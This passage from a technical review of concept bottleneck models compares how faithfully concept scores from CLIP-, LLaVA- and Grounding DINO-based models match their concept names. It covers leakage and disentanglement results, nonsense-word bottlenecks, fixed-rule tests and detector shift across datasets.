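Disentanglement measures whether each score carries information about just one concept. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts each human label from all the scores, which shows how much each score contributes to each prediction. A score that helps predict only one label gets a disentanglement of 1, and one that helps equally with all labels gets 0. With four concepts, a score that contributes equally to two labels and nothing to the others gets 0.5.

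The oracle impurity score allows for concepts that tend to occur together, such as beards and moustaches. It repeats the random forest procedure with human labels as the inputs, then adds up the squared differences between the two sets of contributions. An impurity of zero means the concept scores have no correlations beyond those in the labels.

On CelebA, the models had to predict the gender label from the other 39 attributes:

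| Model | Source of concept labels | F1 for gender | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | People | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-trained bottleneck | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The last three models used CLIP embeddings and predicted gender best, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99. They also had the worst disentanglement and impurity, and their concept scores agreed only weakly with the human labels. Judged by F1 alone, LF-CBM would appear to have the best concepts. CLIP embeddings probably make gender easy to predict, so even 39 scores that poorly match their concept names can preserve it.

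LLaVA's leakage of 0.99 probably comes from the class name in its prompt, which on CelebA revealed the person's gender. Grounding DINO also seems to have received the class. But this can't fully explain the leakage, because the bottlenecks trained on these two models' labels had the lowest leakage on Shapes3d.

The leakage measure compares graded scores with yes-or-no labels, and a graded score for "heavy makeup" can legitimately carry more information than a yes or no. Some of the 0.41 for the ordinary bottleneck may come from this difference. On CUB, leakage was at most 0.10 for every model, but the species-level labels are unusually good at predicting the species, so a model's scores are unlikely to do better. LF-CBM's leakage of 0.01 on CUB therefore doesn't mean that its scores measure the concepts they are named after.

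### Bottlenecks made of meaningless words

High class accuracy does not validate a model's concepts, because a model can achieve it even when the concept names are nonsense or unrelated to the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from random strings such as "yeoxs" and from the vocabulary of Wikipedia's article on Roman law. Both classified more than 85% of photos correctly on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

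This happens for the same reason as with the random directions described earlier. When both steps of the model are linear and there are enough scores, the final classifier can recover the information needed for its predictions from the embedding, whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear layer in the part of the model that computes concept scores. With this layer, using irrelevant words instead of relevant concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. They argue that the layer forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but that claim seems too strong. Accuracy was about 85% with relevant concepts, so it was still roughly 60% with irrelevant words, while guessing would give 1%. The layer makes accuracy sensitive to the choice of words, but plenty of class information still reaches the prediction when the words are irrelevant.

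They also offer a check that doesn't require training a bottleneck. It measures how evenly each image's similarity is spread over its 100 highest-scoring concepts. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 concepts, while Roman law terms had 4.50, equivalent to about 90. On CUB the gap was much smaller, with equivalents of 74 for relevant concepts and 89 for Roman law terms. This check can reveal that a list of words has nothing to do with the images, but not that a truck detector has been mislabelled "wheels", because that detector would also respond selectively.

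In VLG-CBM, nonsense concepts can lead to correct predictions for a different reason. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every bird attribute with a phrase like "bird pizza" and found cases where the model still predicted the right species using only one or two of these phrases. Each species had its own list of phrases, and the annotator checked each photo only for the phrases on its species' list. A positive label for "bird pizza" therefore identified the species, regardless of what in the photo had triggered it.

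Schmalwasser and colleagues used a stricter test than changing the names. They fixed the final classifier's rule in advance from the true concepts, such as "red, striped and square means class 7", instead of training the classifier on the model's concept scores. A trained classifier can learn to decode badly named scores, but a fixed rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. They tried the test on Elements, a dataset of synthetic images with 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture. LF-CBM with CLIP had a class accuracy of 99% with a trained classifier and 54% with the fixed rule. VLG-CBM fell from 100% to 4%, barely above guessing, because Grounding DINO was poor at recognising the synthetic shapes. Any team with a known rule linking concepts to classes can easily run this test, and it should be standard.

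### When detection is enough

Many uses of concept scores involve no claim about how a model decides. Someone searching a photo library for wheels needs good precision and recall, even if the detector achieves them by recognising trucks. That shortcut becomes a problem only when they search for something unusual, such as boats on trailers.

Detection can also reveal problems in a dataset. Kim and colleagues learned a "CEO" direction from ImageNet images, then sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar photos showed pinstripes, which suggests that the example images of CEOs mostly showed people in suits. This is useful to know whether or not any classifier uses the direction.

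Even an unreliable detector can give a good estimate of how common a concept is, provided that its error rates are known:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The "metallic" detector in the earlier 1,000-photo example flagged 30% of photos, with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.225. The formula gives 0.075/0.375 = 20%, the same share that people labelled metallic.

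Hu and colleagues' monitor flagged a model's errors without using the concept names, so it should be judged by how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises. A wrong name matters only when someone reads the alarm and relies on the name to fix the model, for example by trying to correct how it handles "wheels".

Explanations have a different standard. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) argues that an explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning, not what people would like to hear. In Kim and colleagues' medical example, an explanation chosen to match medical textbooks would have hidden a problem with the model. Their classifier graded diabetic eye disease, and TCAV gave a fairly high score for mild disease to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The classifier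 often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

### Moving a detector to a new setting

All these uses assume that the detector performs the same way on the new images as it did before. Suppose the "metallic" detector is used on a new collection, where its false-positive rate is 0.15 instead of 0.225. If 20% of the photos are again metallic, it will flag 24% of them, and the formula with the old error rates will give a true share of only 4%.

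Schmalwasser and colleagues measured what happens to concept directions when the images change. They learned directions for Elements from four kinds of image, then applied them to pictures of single objects:

| Images used to learn the directions | Cosine with the true direction | Concept accuracy, same kind of image | Concept accuracy, single objects | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
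|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different patterns | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The last row is the most worrying. A researcher who validated those directions on the images that produced them would have found 98% accuracy, and the trained classifier's results on the new images would not have revealed the failure at all. Those directions need replacing. The second row shows a milder problem. The directions were almost exactly right and the fixed rule still worked, so the concept accuracy of 70% probably reflects a bad threshold, which a few labelled images from the new setting would be enough to correct.

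Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a warning sign that needs no concept labels. A researcher trains a classifier to tell the old images' embeddings from the new ones and calculates 2 × (1 − 2 × its error rate). The result is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1.8 if the classifier is wrong only 5% of the time. On Elements, the correlation between this figure and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9, though across only four sets of synthetic images. A high figure can be a false alarm, since a watermark on every new photo would make the sets easy to tell apart without necessarily affecting the "metallic" score.

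A concept's direction changes from one model to another, because the same caption has a different embedding in SigLIP than in CLIP. The typical size of the cosines also differs, so a threshold chosen for one model is meaningless in the other. Tapli and colleagues conclude that researchers have to assess a set of concepts separately for each vision-language model. Scores computed through a map between models, like the one for the ResNet18, also need separate assessment for each model. Findings about importance also transfer only partly, judging by the agreement of about 0.5 between models' rankings in Teneggi and Sulam's tests on the animal dataset.

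A new group of raters can change the correct labels even when the images and the model stay the same, and comparing embeddings won't detect the change. If a detector agrees with crowd workers on 90% of photos, and the workers agree with ornithologists on 80%, the detector could agree with the ornithologists on anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the two disagree with the workers on the same photos. Measuring that agreement requires labels from ornithologists. If they label 200 randomly chosen photos and agree with the detector on about 90%, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points.
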